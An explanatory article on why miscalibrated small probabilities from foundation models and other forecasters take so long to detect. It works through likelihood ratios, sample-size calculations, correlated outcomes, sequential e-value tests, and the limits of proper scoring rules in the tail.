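# How Quickly Calibration Errors on Rare Events Are Detected in Large Foundation Models

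## Calibration, rare events and the feedback loop

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. The forecaster can be a meteorologist, a bank's risk department or a foundation model, which is a large model trained on very broad data, such as much of the web, and used for many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind, and people now ask them how likely a given bank is to fail this year, or how likely a pandemic is before 2030. Such events are rare, meaning that their true probability in the stated period is a few per cent or less. Errors about common events soon show up in the outcomes, but rare events provide few informative outcomes, and those come late, so a wrong small probability can stay in use for a long time before anyone has good evidence against it.

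### Calibration and its measures

Suppose a model gives each of 100 companies a 5% chance of going bankrupt within a year. If five do, the forecasts are calibrated. If fifteen do, the model has understated the risk threefold. A systematic gap like this is called miscalibration. Four or seven bankruptcies would be weak evidence either way, because the count can vary that much by chance.

The forecasts need not all be equal. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines calibration on a set of events as a match between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events that occur. If fifty companies each have a 2% forecast of bankruptcy and another fifty each have an 8% forecast, the expected total is therefore also five, with one bankruptcy in the first group and four in the second. Calibration in this sense gives the expected number of events but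 not which ones will occur. The total can also match by coincidence, for example if four of the 2% companies and one of the 8% companies go bankrupt. Analysts therefore usually check each level of probability separately.

They do so with a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability and the vertical axis the observed frequency. The analyst groups forecasts of similar probability into bins and plots one point per bin. Calibrated forecasts give points on or near the diagonal. A point above it means that the event happened more often than forecast, and a point below it less often. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew such diagrams for 86 day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, in the summer of 2016. On days when the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put the chance of rain between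 about 17% and 38%, it rained 12.5% of the time, so that stretch of the diagram lies below the diagonal. For another forecasting method at Niamey, going from nine bins to ten or eleven changed the diagram drastically, because a bin with few forecasts can produce a spike by chance. To address this, Dimitriadis and colleagues let an algorithm choose the bins. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far perfectly calibrated forecasts would stray from it by chance.

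Forecasts of rare events fall in the bottom left corner of the diagram. With ten equal bins, forecasts of 0.5% and 9% land in the same bin. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found language models overconfident about events they rated as likely, but decently calibrated on events they put below 10%. That result describes forecasts below 10% as a group, and doesn't show whether the models' 1% forecasts came true 1% of the time.

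Several scores summarize the comparison in one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, so a 5% forecast scores 0.0025 if nothing happens and 0.9025 if the event occurs. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating true beliefs. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed frequency across the bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) calculates it for nine animal classifications and gets 0.104, where 0 is perfect. The usual version of this measure uses only the model's top answer, so it leaves out a 4% chance that the model gave to a rare alternative.

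The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates forecasts of a quantity by summing the Brier score over all thresholds. If a forecast puts half its probability on 10 mm of rain and half on 20 mm, and 10 mm falls, the score is 2.5 mm. Like the Brier score, the CRPS rewards more than calibration. A model that gave every company the average bankruptcy rate would be calibrated but useless for telling them apart. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes the aim as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

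### Where a model's probabilities come from

A language model can be 90% confident that its answer to a history question is right, and it can give a 90% chance that a government will fall. A tester can look up the history answer, but has to wait to see whether the government falls, and even then the outcome doesn't reveal the true probability. Most of what researchers know about the methods below comes from questions with existing answers, and it only partly applies to forecasts.

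One source of forecasts is the model's token probabilities. A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If a user asks whether a bank will fail and allows only "yes" or "no", the probability of the "yes" token can serve as the forecast, and it can be very small, such as 0.0003. But some companies do not give customers these probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI and Claude among the interfaces without them. Alignment tuning, the later training that makes a model helpful and well-behaved, can also make token probabilities less well calibrated.

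More often, researchers ask for a percentage and read it from the reply, so that "a 20% chance" becomes 0.2. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), these stated numbers can be better calibrated than token probabilities after alignment tuning. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reach opposite conclusions and shows that which of the two is better calibrated can depend on how one measures, even when the answers are identical.

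For small probabilities, the bigger worry is that models tend to give round numbers. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight confidence values, from 60% to 98%, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Its lowest implied chance of error was therefore 2%. A forecaster with the same habit could not distinguish a one-in-fifty event from a one-in-a-thousand event. Weighting each digit of the stated percentage by its token probability gave at least 630 distinct values per dataset, but this method requires token probabilities, which some companies withhold.

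A user can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and use the share of replies that say yes as the probability estimate. Merdjanovska and colleagues used four samples, so their smallest possible share above zero was 25%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) used up to eight, which lowers that minimum to 12.5%. More samples would allow smaller estimates, though they take more computation, but they would not help with a model that puts an event at 3% and therefore reasonably answers "no" every time. The share of replies measures how consistent the answer is, and for a rare event a consistent "no" is compatible with almost any small probability.

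A time series foundation model learns from a large collection of numerical series, such as electricity demand or hospital admissions, and then forecasts series that were not in its training data. Some of these models predict quantiles directly. The 1% quantile, for example, is the value below which the outcome should fall one time in a hundred. Other models output a whole distribution or a set of random future paths, from which the user calculates quantiles.

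How far a forecast extends into the tails depends on the model's design. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, gives nine quantiles from the 10th to the 90th percentile (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026, *Foundation or Formula?*), so it does not forecast where within the top or bottom tenth an outcome might fall. Amazon's Chronos-2 includes the 1st and 99th percentiles, which Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026, *Chronos-2*) added with rare events in mind.

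A model can output a 1% quantile that is wrong. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared four models on 42 forecasting tasks. The share of outcomes below the 1% quantile was off by an average of 15.4 percentage points for Sundial and 13.3 points for the small version of Chronos-T5, an older relative of Chronos-2. Since a share cannot fall below zero, errors this large mean that outcomes forecast to occur one time in a hundred occurred roughly one time in seven. Chronos-2 and Moirai-Base were off by 1.0 point. The study describes these two as better calibrated in the tails, which is true in absolute terms, but an error of one point is as large as the 1% probability being forecast.

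### What web text does and does not supply

Estimating how often banks fail requires data on both the failures and all the years in which banks did not fail. Many web pages cover the failures, but few record that a particular bank survived a particular year.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned the assumption that people write about things roughly as often as they happen, and named the mismatch reporting bias. People seldom write down the obvious, so "people murder" appears more often than "people breathe". News text mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes are more common. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compared causes of death in the United States with news coverage. Homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000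 times its share. Heart disease and stroke received much less coverage than their share of deaths.

More text does not obviously fix this. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied collections of image captions and estimated that only about 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, one of the largest, contained a genuine negation. Models with more data and more parameters did not by default learn the skills missing from the captions, because people who write captions leave the same things out however many captions are collected. Captions are a special kind of text, but few people have a reason to write a negation like "no outbreak occurred this year" either.

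Shwartz and Choi's *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020) found that language models tended to overestimate very rare events, amplifying the bias in their training text. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones when the possible event is atypical. These findings apply most directly to the probabilities models give to words and sentences. A current model that reasons before stating a percentage can also use registers of failed banks, actuarial tables and explanations of why banks fail, all of which are on the web. It can divide the number of failures by the number of banks and adjust from there. For an event with no such table, such as a kind of financial crash that has not happened yet, it has to rely on stories and analogies. The first stage of training does not check the resulting estimate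 against real outcomes, because it only compares the model's guess with the next word somebody wrote.

### The feedback loop and its delays

Forecasters get better at this through feedback, which runs in a loop of four steps:

1. The model gives a probability, and someone records it with the date and the exact event.
2. The event happens, or the deadline passes without it.
3. An analyst compares a batch of forecasts with their outcomes.
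4. Developers correct the model, or users adjust its numbers before they rely on them.

For the rain forecasts at Niamey, the second step took a day, and one summer gave 86 outcomes. This step takes longer for questions about world affairs. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments. Participants in these tournaments update their forecasts until a question closes, and the organisers score them once it resolves, meaning its outcome is known. Half the questions had not resolved when Zou and colleagues collected them, so they could not yet be used to measure calibration, and some concerned events decades away.

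The fourth step also has a problem, because corrections learned only from common outcomes can make tail errors worse. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested corrections learned from the earliest 20% of each model's forecasts on the later ones. One standard method, isotonic regression, reduced the average error for 62% of model-dataset pairs. When fitted only to quantiles between 10% and 90%, it raised the error at the 1% quantile from 7.7 to 10.3 percentage points. Including the tail quantiles in the fitting reduced that error to 1.9 points. Another method, which extrapolates a smooth curve, reduced the tail error to 3.9 points using only the middle quantiles, so common outcomes help somewhat, but less than outcomes from the tail.

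The detection lag is the time from the first wrong forecast to sound evidence that the forecasts are wrong. It includes the wait for each outcome and the time needed to gather enough outcomes. If a model gives each of 100 banks a 1% chance of failing within a year when the true figure is 3%, the surviving banks provide no conclusive evidence until the year is over. The first year should bring about three failures where the model implied one, but three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the model were right. Asking about more banks gathers outcomes faster but doesn't shorten the wait for each one. Asking about single months shortens the wait, but a 1% annual risk is less than 0.1% a month, so it takes many more forecasts to see the same number of failures.

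The last part of the lag is the time until somebody notices the pattern, and it has no natural limit. Recorded evidence can go unnoticed for years if nobody groups it in the right way. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the model was overconfident by 0.22 on one group of inputs and underconfident by 0.05 on another, but the reliability diagram for all inputs combined was close to the diagonal, so anyone who looked only at that diagram would have judged the model well calibrated.

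### Three kinds of rarity

Everything so far concerns rare events in the world, such as bank failures and pandemics, where testers have to wait for the outcome. Researchers also use "rare" for two other situations, in which the feedback loop works differently.

Some inputs are rare, such as a scan of an unusual disease that a hospital's model may receive once in a thousand patients. The patient already has the disease, and a specialist can often confirm it soon. Testers can also collect such scans from archives, so they may hardly have to wait. The difficulty is finding enough of these scans and examining them separately. If they make up 1% of a test and the model is overconfident on them by 0.22, they add only about 0.002 to the overall calibration error. Specialists may also disagree about the diagnosis, which leaves no settled outcome for comparison.

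The rare event can also be something the model does, such as giving dangerous instructions that it almost always refuses to give. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs whose probability lies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Such small probabilities matter because a service that produces a billion replies a day would have a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day on average. The probability here is usually a tester's estimate about the model, not a forecast by the model. The tester can run the model at any time, so testing is limited by computing power and the ability to recognise the failure when it appears.

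Plain repetition is inefficient because a one-in-a-million failure takes a million runs on average to appear once. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) put more of the computation into partial replies that look more likely to end in the failure. Another approach estimates the small probability by multiplying larger ones. For example, if a failure requires six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, its probability is one in a million, and a tester can estimate each one-in-ten chance from a few hundred runs.

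## How many outcomes it takes to expose a wrong small probability

A 1% forecast for each of 100 banks whose true risk is 3% may well look acceptable after one year. When events are rare, each outcome adds very little evidence on average, so testers need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to detect such an error, and even more if the outcomes share a cause.

### The evidence in one forecast

Let p be the model's stated probability of an event and q the true probability. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely an outcome is under q as under p. It equals q/p when the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − p) when it doesn't. A ratio of 20 means that the outcomes favour q over p by 20 to 1.

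Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1% to events that happen 0.5% of the time. Each event that occurs multiplies the likelihood ratio favoring 0.5% over 0.1% by five, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. Two occurrences in a row would give a ratio of 25 to 1. But if only one event occurs, about 400 forecasts without an event bring the ratio back to even.

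The ratios of independent forecasts multiply, so their logarithms add up. Since the event happens with probability q, the average logarithm per forecast is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model is right and positive if it is wrong. Reaching 20 to 1 requires the logarithms to add up to ln 20, about 3.00. For a stated 1% and a true 5%, the first term is 0.05 × 1.609 = 0.0805 and the second is 0.95 × (−0.0412) = −0.0392. The sum is 0.0413, and 3.00 divided by 0.0413 gives 73 forecasts.

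The table repeats the calculation for forecasts that understate the true probability fivefold, at three probability levels, and for one forecast that overstates it. The last two columns assume that outcomes for forecasts at each level arrive at a steady rate.

| Stated | True | Forecasts for 20 to 1 | Events the model implies | Events to expect | Time at 10 outcomes a month | Time at 100 a month |
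|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 6 | 0.6 | 3 | under 3 weeks | 2 days |
| 1% | 5% | 73 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 740 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 6 years | 7 months |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 1,250 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 10 years | 12 months |

In the first three rows, it takes three or four events to expose the error, however rare the event is. A rarer event means more forecasts where the event doesn't happen, so once the probabilities are small, making the event ten times rarer means the test needs ten times as many forecasts.

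The size of the error matters even more. Detecting the error takes about 210 forecasts if a model assigns 0.1% to events whose true probability is 1%, but about 7,700 if the true probability is 0.2%. For the banks, with a stated probability of 1% and a true probability of 3%, it takes about 230 forecasts, so a tester with 100 banks would have to wait until the end of the third year.

These counts are averages, so some tests will need more forecasts. If the true probability is 0.5%, 740 forecasts have about an even chance of producing four or more events. Four events would give odds of 33 to 1 against the model, but three would give only 6.5 to 1. A tester who wants an 83% chance of reaching odds of 20 to 1 needs about 1,650 forecasts.

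Overstated risks take longer to expose than understated ones because the evidence comes mostly from events that don't happen. If the stated probability is 0.5% and the true probability is 0.1%, each forecast whose event doesn't happen increases the evidence of overstatement by 0.4%, while a single event divides it by five. This asymmetry is fairly convenient because understating a risk usually does more harm than overstating it.

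### From counts to calendar time

Only forecasts at the relevant probability level count towards these totals. ForecastBench, a live test of forecasting ability, has 500 questions per round, according to *The copier line*. If a model put ten of them near 0.1%, a round would supply only ten useful outcomes. The forecast horizon adds to the delay. If 100 year-long questions at that level resolve each month, the first outcomes arrive after twelve months and the 740th about seven months later, so the detection lag is around 19 months.

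Pooling forecasts of different probabilities can expose an error sooner. If a model understates every small probability fivefold, one forecast of 2% for an event with a true chance of 10% provides as much evidence as about 21 forecasts of 0.1%. A tester could then find the error among moderately rare events, but it is risky to infer that the rarest forecasts have it too. For example, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* found that one correction, fitted only to the middle of the distribution, made the 1% quantile worse.

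### When nothing happens

Testers often have a long record with no events. If a model gives each event a probability of 0.5% and the outcomes are independent, the probability of seeing no events in n forecasts is 0.995^n. This first falls below 5% at n = 598, so a tester needs at least 598 forecasts without an event to reject the 0.5% figure at the usual 5% significance level.

The general version is the rule of three, which says that if n independent trials produce no event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event's probability is about 3/n. The three is again ln 20. If the event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is roughly e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. A hundred years without an event are therefore compatible with an annual risk of up to about 3%, and a thousand forecasts without an event are compatible with a risk of up to about 0.3%.

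A series of forecasts in which the event never occurs can show that a stated probability is too high, but it is poor evidence that a low one is right. If the true risk is 0.1%, there is a 55% chance that 598 forecasts will pass without an event. The same record would occur 30% of the time if the risk were 0.2%, and 5% of the time if it were 0.5%. Ruling out 0.1% as too high would take about 3,000 forecasts without an event.

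The 55% also means that the quiet-record test often fails to reject a stated probability that is too high. If the model states 0.5% and the truth is 0.1%, at least one event will occur in the 598 forecasts 45% of the time. If exactly one occurs, the tester needs about 950 forecasts in total to reject 0.5%.

### Outcomes that share a cause

All these counts assume independent outcomes. A thousand questions about bank failures in the same year are not independent, because one financial crisis could decide many of them. The usual correction replaces the number of forecasts n with an effective sample size:

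effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs of outcomes. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For independent outcomes that variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and correlation makes it 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large. The effective n is the number of independent outcomes that would give an average equally uncertain.

A thousand questions count as a thousand independent ones if ρ is 0, and as only one if ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number, to 91 when ρ = 0.01 and about ten when ρ = 0.1. Adding more questions barely helps after that, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01 within each year and none between years, a year supplies at most 100 effective forecasts, so the 740 in the table would take more than seven years however many questions the tester asked.

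Suppose that 0.7% of banks fail in an ordinary year, but that one year in a hundred brings a crisis in which 30% fail. A forecast of 1% for each bank is almost exactly right in the long run. Among a thousand banks, however, about seven fail in an ordinary year, which makes the forecast look slightly high, and about 300 fail in a crisis year, which makes it look thirty times too low. The correlation between any two banks' failures is about 0.09, so the thousand banks have an effective sample size of about 11.

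Even 11 is too high for checking the model's estimates of crisis risk. For that purpose, a year of data on the thousand banks counts as little more than one observation. By the rule of three, thirty years without a crisis would rule out only annual crisis risks above about 10%. Banks in other countries add some independent evidence, but less than you might expect from their number, because crises spread across borders.

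Repeated forecasts of one event are an extreme case. A model that gives a new probability every day for a pandemic before 2030 will make more than a thousand forecasts, but there will be only one outcome to check them against. The daily forecasts can show how the model responds to news, but they count as one observation for calibration.

### Looking after every outcome

The 598-forecast test is valid only if the tester fixes the number of forecasts in advance, as bank supervisors do when they check a year of trading days. Most people who monitor a model instead check the record whenever new outcomes arrive and react when something seems wrong. A tester who waits for any run of 598 forecasts without an event will eventually find one even if 0.5% is exactly right, after about 3,800 forecasts on average.

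Waiting until the planned end of a test can hide a bias. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. A classical test at that point is invalid, because the data prompted the decision to test. If the forecaster waits and the bias reverses in the second half of the year, the two biases can cancel out and make the model look calibrated over the full year.

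Arnold and colleagues solve this with e-values, which can be understood as the returns on bets against the model. A tester starts with €1 and, before each outcome, places a bet at the odds implied by the model's forecast. The e-value is the amount returned per euro staked. If the model is right, the e-value averages at most 1, so the tester cannot expect to make money. The likelihood ratio is one such e-value. If the model is right, it equals q/p with probability p and (1 − q)/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, which averages exactly 1.

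The tester stakes the whole sum again each time, so the money held at any moment is the product of all the e-values so far. If the model is right, the probability that this product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a 1939 result known as Ville's inequality. A tester who looks after every outcome, for as long as they like, therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. If more than one tester in twenty could reach €20 and stop there, testers would on average finish with more than the €1 they started with, which fair bets do not allow.

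The likelihood ratio requires a guess at q, and a bad guess can delay detection or prevent it. Suppose again that the stated probability is 0.1% and the true one is 0.5%. A tester who guesses 0.5% needs 740 forecasts on average to reach a ratio of 20 to 1, while one who guesses 0.2% or 1% needs about 1,200. If the tester guesses 2%, the ratio falls in the long run, and the tester may never find the error despite correctly suspecting that the stated probability was too low.

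Arnold and colleagues base each bet on past outcomes. Their tests apply to forecasts of quantities, such as temperature, and record each outcome's position within the forecast distribution, so an outcome at the 3rd percentile is recorded as 0.03. If the forecasts are calibrated, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast distributions are too narrow, the positions cluster at both ends. Before each new outcome, they estimate the pattern of past positions and bet that it will continue. Every outcome adds some information, even when no rare event occurs, so these tests are faster than a test of a single rare event, but they do not measure the far tail separately.

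In simulations with 360 forecasts, the e-values detected errors about as often as established tests if the tester could stop as soon as the product reached the threshold. If the tester looked only at the final value, the e-values detected fewer errors than a classical test. The classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the positions as a whole are evenly spread, was better at detecting biased forecasts, while the e-values were better at detecting forecasts that were too wide or too narrow.

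Arnold and colleagues then tested about five years of forecasts for 22 German weather stations. For next-day wind gusts at Schwerin, the product had passed 10 million by the end of 2011 but finished close to zero, and the histogram for the whole period looked almost even. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed at the end of 2011, so the bets that had been winning began to lose. On the island of Helgoland, temperatures from January to June were often higher than forecast, while the forecasts for the rest of the year were fairly good. A falling product can therefore mean that the forecasts have improved or that they have become wrong in a new way.

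Longer horizons weaken these tests. If each month a central bank forecasts inflation twelve months ahead, it makes eleven more forecasts before it learns how the first one turned out. Because the bets overlap, multiplying them all together is no longer valid. Arnold and colleagues split the forecasts into twelve sequences, one for each calendar month, multiply within each sequence and average the results. To get a guarantee that holds even when the results are checked continually, they also apply a penalty of e × ln(h), where e is about 2.718 and h is the number of overlapping periods. With twelve periods the penalty is 6.75, so the average of the highest values the sequences have reached must be 135 instead of 20.

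### Errors that arrive in episodes

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied this method to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The forecasts came from several standard models, run as if in real time, with horizons of one, three, six and twelve months. There are 470 monthly forecasts for the United States, starting in 1986, and 175 for the euro area, starting in 2010.

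Calibration errors came mostly in distinct episodes. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series together, were overconfident. The evidence against them rose sharply during the 2008–2009 financial crisis for the United States and during the 2021–2022 inflation surge for the euro area. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full record did not reject their one-month forecasts in either region. For one version of the model, the evidence against the euro area's three-month forecasts crossed the rejection threshold by the middle of 2021, while the surge was still under way.

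The contrast is even clearer for another model, which summarises many economic series by a few common factors. For its one-month forecasts in the euro area, the running product stayed near 1 for most of the record, then began to rise steeply in late 2022 and reached about 10 million. The full-record test showed no sign of miscalibration, with a p-value of 0.815. For the same model in the United States, the product reached about 10,000 during the 1990s because the forecasts were too wide. The forecasts were too narrow in the early 2000s, and the two errors largely cancelled out over the whole record, so the full-record test gave a p-value of 0.97.

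The sequential test did not always outperform the full-record test. For three-month-ahead US forecasts from a distributional random forest, a machine-learning method, only the full-record test suggested an error (p = 0.016). The same happened at several other long horizons, where splitting the record leaves each sequence with little data. Some of those full-record rejections may be false alarms, since the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent outcomes and overlapping forecasts violate that assumption. For the factor model's six-month US forecasts, strong evidence of an error did not accumulate until 2021, although the financial crisis had already raised the product somewhat.

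A sequential test can react within months once a crisis begins, but it has little evidence to work with before then. Grob and colleagues judge that the euro-area factor model was calibrated before the shock, and the outcomes up to then fit that view. They would fit almost as well if the model had understated the small chance of a surge all along, because in a calm decade a forecaster who allows for a rare surge gets nearly the same results as one who ignores it.

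### What one surprise proves

When an event that forecasters considered unlikely happens, people often take that single event as proof that the forecasters were wrong. A recent event of this kind involved the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

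By the formula above, the strength of the evidence against the 5% forecast is q/p. Compared with a rival forecast of 25%, the event is 5 to 1 evidence against the forecasters. Someone who had given odds of 20 to 1 that they were well calibrated, because of their good record on other questions, should still give 4 to 1. One event can provide evidence of at most 20 to 1, and only in favour of a rival forecast of 100% for the solution. If the true frequency were 25%, it would take about 13 independent forecasts of 5% to reach 20 to 1 on average.

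Even 5 to 1 overstates the evidence if someone chose the example because it was surprising. Out of twenty independent events with a true probability of 5%, at least one will happen 64% of the time, so a critic who searches the record afterwards will usually find a striking failure even if the forecaster was perfectly calibrated. The rival forecast can also be selected afterwards, because when enough people make predictions, someone will have predicted almost any outcome. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the advance in mathematics.

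Registering a claim in advance avoids this problem. *The copier line* gives special weight to two entrants in ForecastBench because other people had named them three weeks before the test. Their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017. If the analyst had instead searched through 50 entrants with no real advantage, at least one would have had a p-value of 0.017 or lower by luck more than half the time.

However, the Millennium Prize forecast is one of many forecasts of AI progress that Todd lists as too slow. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of this kind around 2054, and Todd himself gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached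 $100 billion by July. Todd also reports forecasts that held up, such as one that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

So many misses in one direction are unlikely to be luck, but AI progressed faster than most forecasters assumed, and that one wrong assumption could have produced them all. The misses are good evidence that forecasters misjudged the pace of AI, but weak evidence about the same people's 5% forecasts on elections or wars. For the same reason, the solution of a second Millennium Prize problem adds little. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and independent mathematicians verified the proof with several proof-checking programs, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

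Forecasting errors look smaller when the list of questions is fixed in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts of benchmark scores with the results at the end of the year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the best model reached 72.6%. They clearly failed on a cybersecurity benchmark, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasts also tended to underestimate progress, but by much less than a list of the worst misses would suggest. Because they are forecasts of typical scores, they do not test small probabilities directly.

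Whether the 5% forecast failed depends on what counts as solving a problem. Both prizes remained unclaimed on 3 December 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The Clay Institute considers an award only after a solution has been published in a peer-reviewed journal and has then gone through a two-year review period. Under that standard, no AI solution announced in 2026 could have counted that year, and even 5% would have been too high. The 5% forecast suggests that forecasters had a looser standard in mind, such as a correct proof, and by that standard the event happened.

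The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a similar question with the strict standard. Its expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040, where "solved" meant that the Clay Institute had accepted the solution. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 mainly because the two-year rule made a decision by then almost impossible. He gave 40% for 2030. The 2% forecast will almost certainly earn a good Brier score, even though AI had solved two of the problems by November 2026. That score will reflect a careful reading of the prize rules and will show hardly anything about how well Mayland judged AI's mathematical ability.

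## Which scores and tests reveal errors in the tail

Forecasting leaderboards usually rank models by their average score over all questions. This average is a poor guide for rare events because even a fivefold error in a small probability hardly changes it. Scoring only the extreme cases is even worse. Checking the tail separately does reveal such errors, but it requires many extreme outcomes.

### What an average score hides

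If a model states a probability p for an event whose true probability is q, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for the error. If the model states 0.1% and the true probability is 0.5%, the penalty is 0.004², or 0.000016, while the first term is 0.004975. Stating 50% when the true probability is 60% adds a penalty of 0.01, which is 625 times as large. Yet an insurer who relied on the 0.1% forecast would charge only a fifth of the premium needed to cover the claims.

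Chance easily hides such a small penalty. Compared with the score of a forecaster who correctly states 0.5%, the model's score is better by 0.000024 when the event doesn't occur and worse by about 0.008 when it does. A tester would need about 5,000 forecasts before the expected difference between the two average scores reached two standard errors. With fewer forecasts, the model may well get the better score. In 22% of runs of 300 forecasts, for example, the event never occurs, and the model scores better despite understating the risk fivefold.

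The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, and it is more sensitive to small probabilities. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An error raises the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. The increase is 0.0041 for the 0.1% forecast and 0.020 for the 50% forecast, so it is now only five times as large for the second error as for the first. However, a single event can dominate the average, and a model that rounds a tiny probability down to zero gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

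### Why no score can settle the far tail

A forecast of a quantity, such as the damage from a flood, can have the wrong tail and still get an expected score as close as you like to the best possible. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* for every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, as long as the possible forecasts include some with a heavier tail than the true distribution.

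The proof mixes a little of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose flood damage, in millions of euros, exceeds x with probability e^(−x), so the average is 1 million. A forecaster gives this distribution a weight of 99.9% and the remaining 0.1% to another, in which damage exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)². The second distribution also has an average of 1 million, but its tail is much heavier. The true chance of more than 20 million in damage is about two in a billion. The forecast probability is 2.3 in a million, 1,100 times too high. The best possible expected CRPS is 0.5, and the forecaster's is worse by 0.000000026.

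Giving the heavy distribution a smaller weight brings the score even closer to the best one, but the tail stays wrong because the heavy distribution always dominates far enough out. The CRPS penalty is the same if the roles are reversed. If the mixture is the truth and the forecast leaves out the heavy part, it understates the chance of 20 million in damage 1,100-fold, and its score is again 0.000000026 worse than the best one.

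A strictly proper rule still gives the true distribution the best expected score, but the theorem implies that the difference between the two forecasts can be too small to detect with any realistic number of outcomes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together doesn't help. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that foundation models that work on tables of data can have similar average scores but different tails.

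The result concerns the tail in the limit, for example how fast probabilities shrink as damage grows without bound. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often need something less extreme, such as a high quantile. Given enough outcomes, a suitable score can check a stated 99th percentile. It can also check a stated expected shortfall, the average loss beyond such a quantile, if the forecaster also states the quantile.

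### The forecaster's dilemma

Ordinary outcomes dominate the average score, but leaving them out and judging forecasters only when something extreme happened rewards anyone who always predicts disaster. If only days with a market crash count, a forecaster who states a 100% chance of a crash every morning gets a perfect score.

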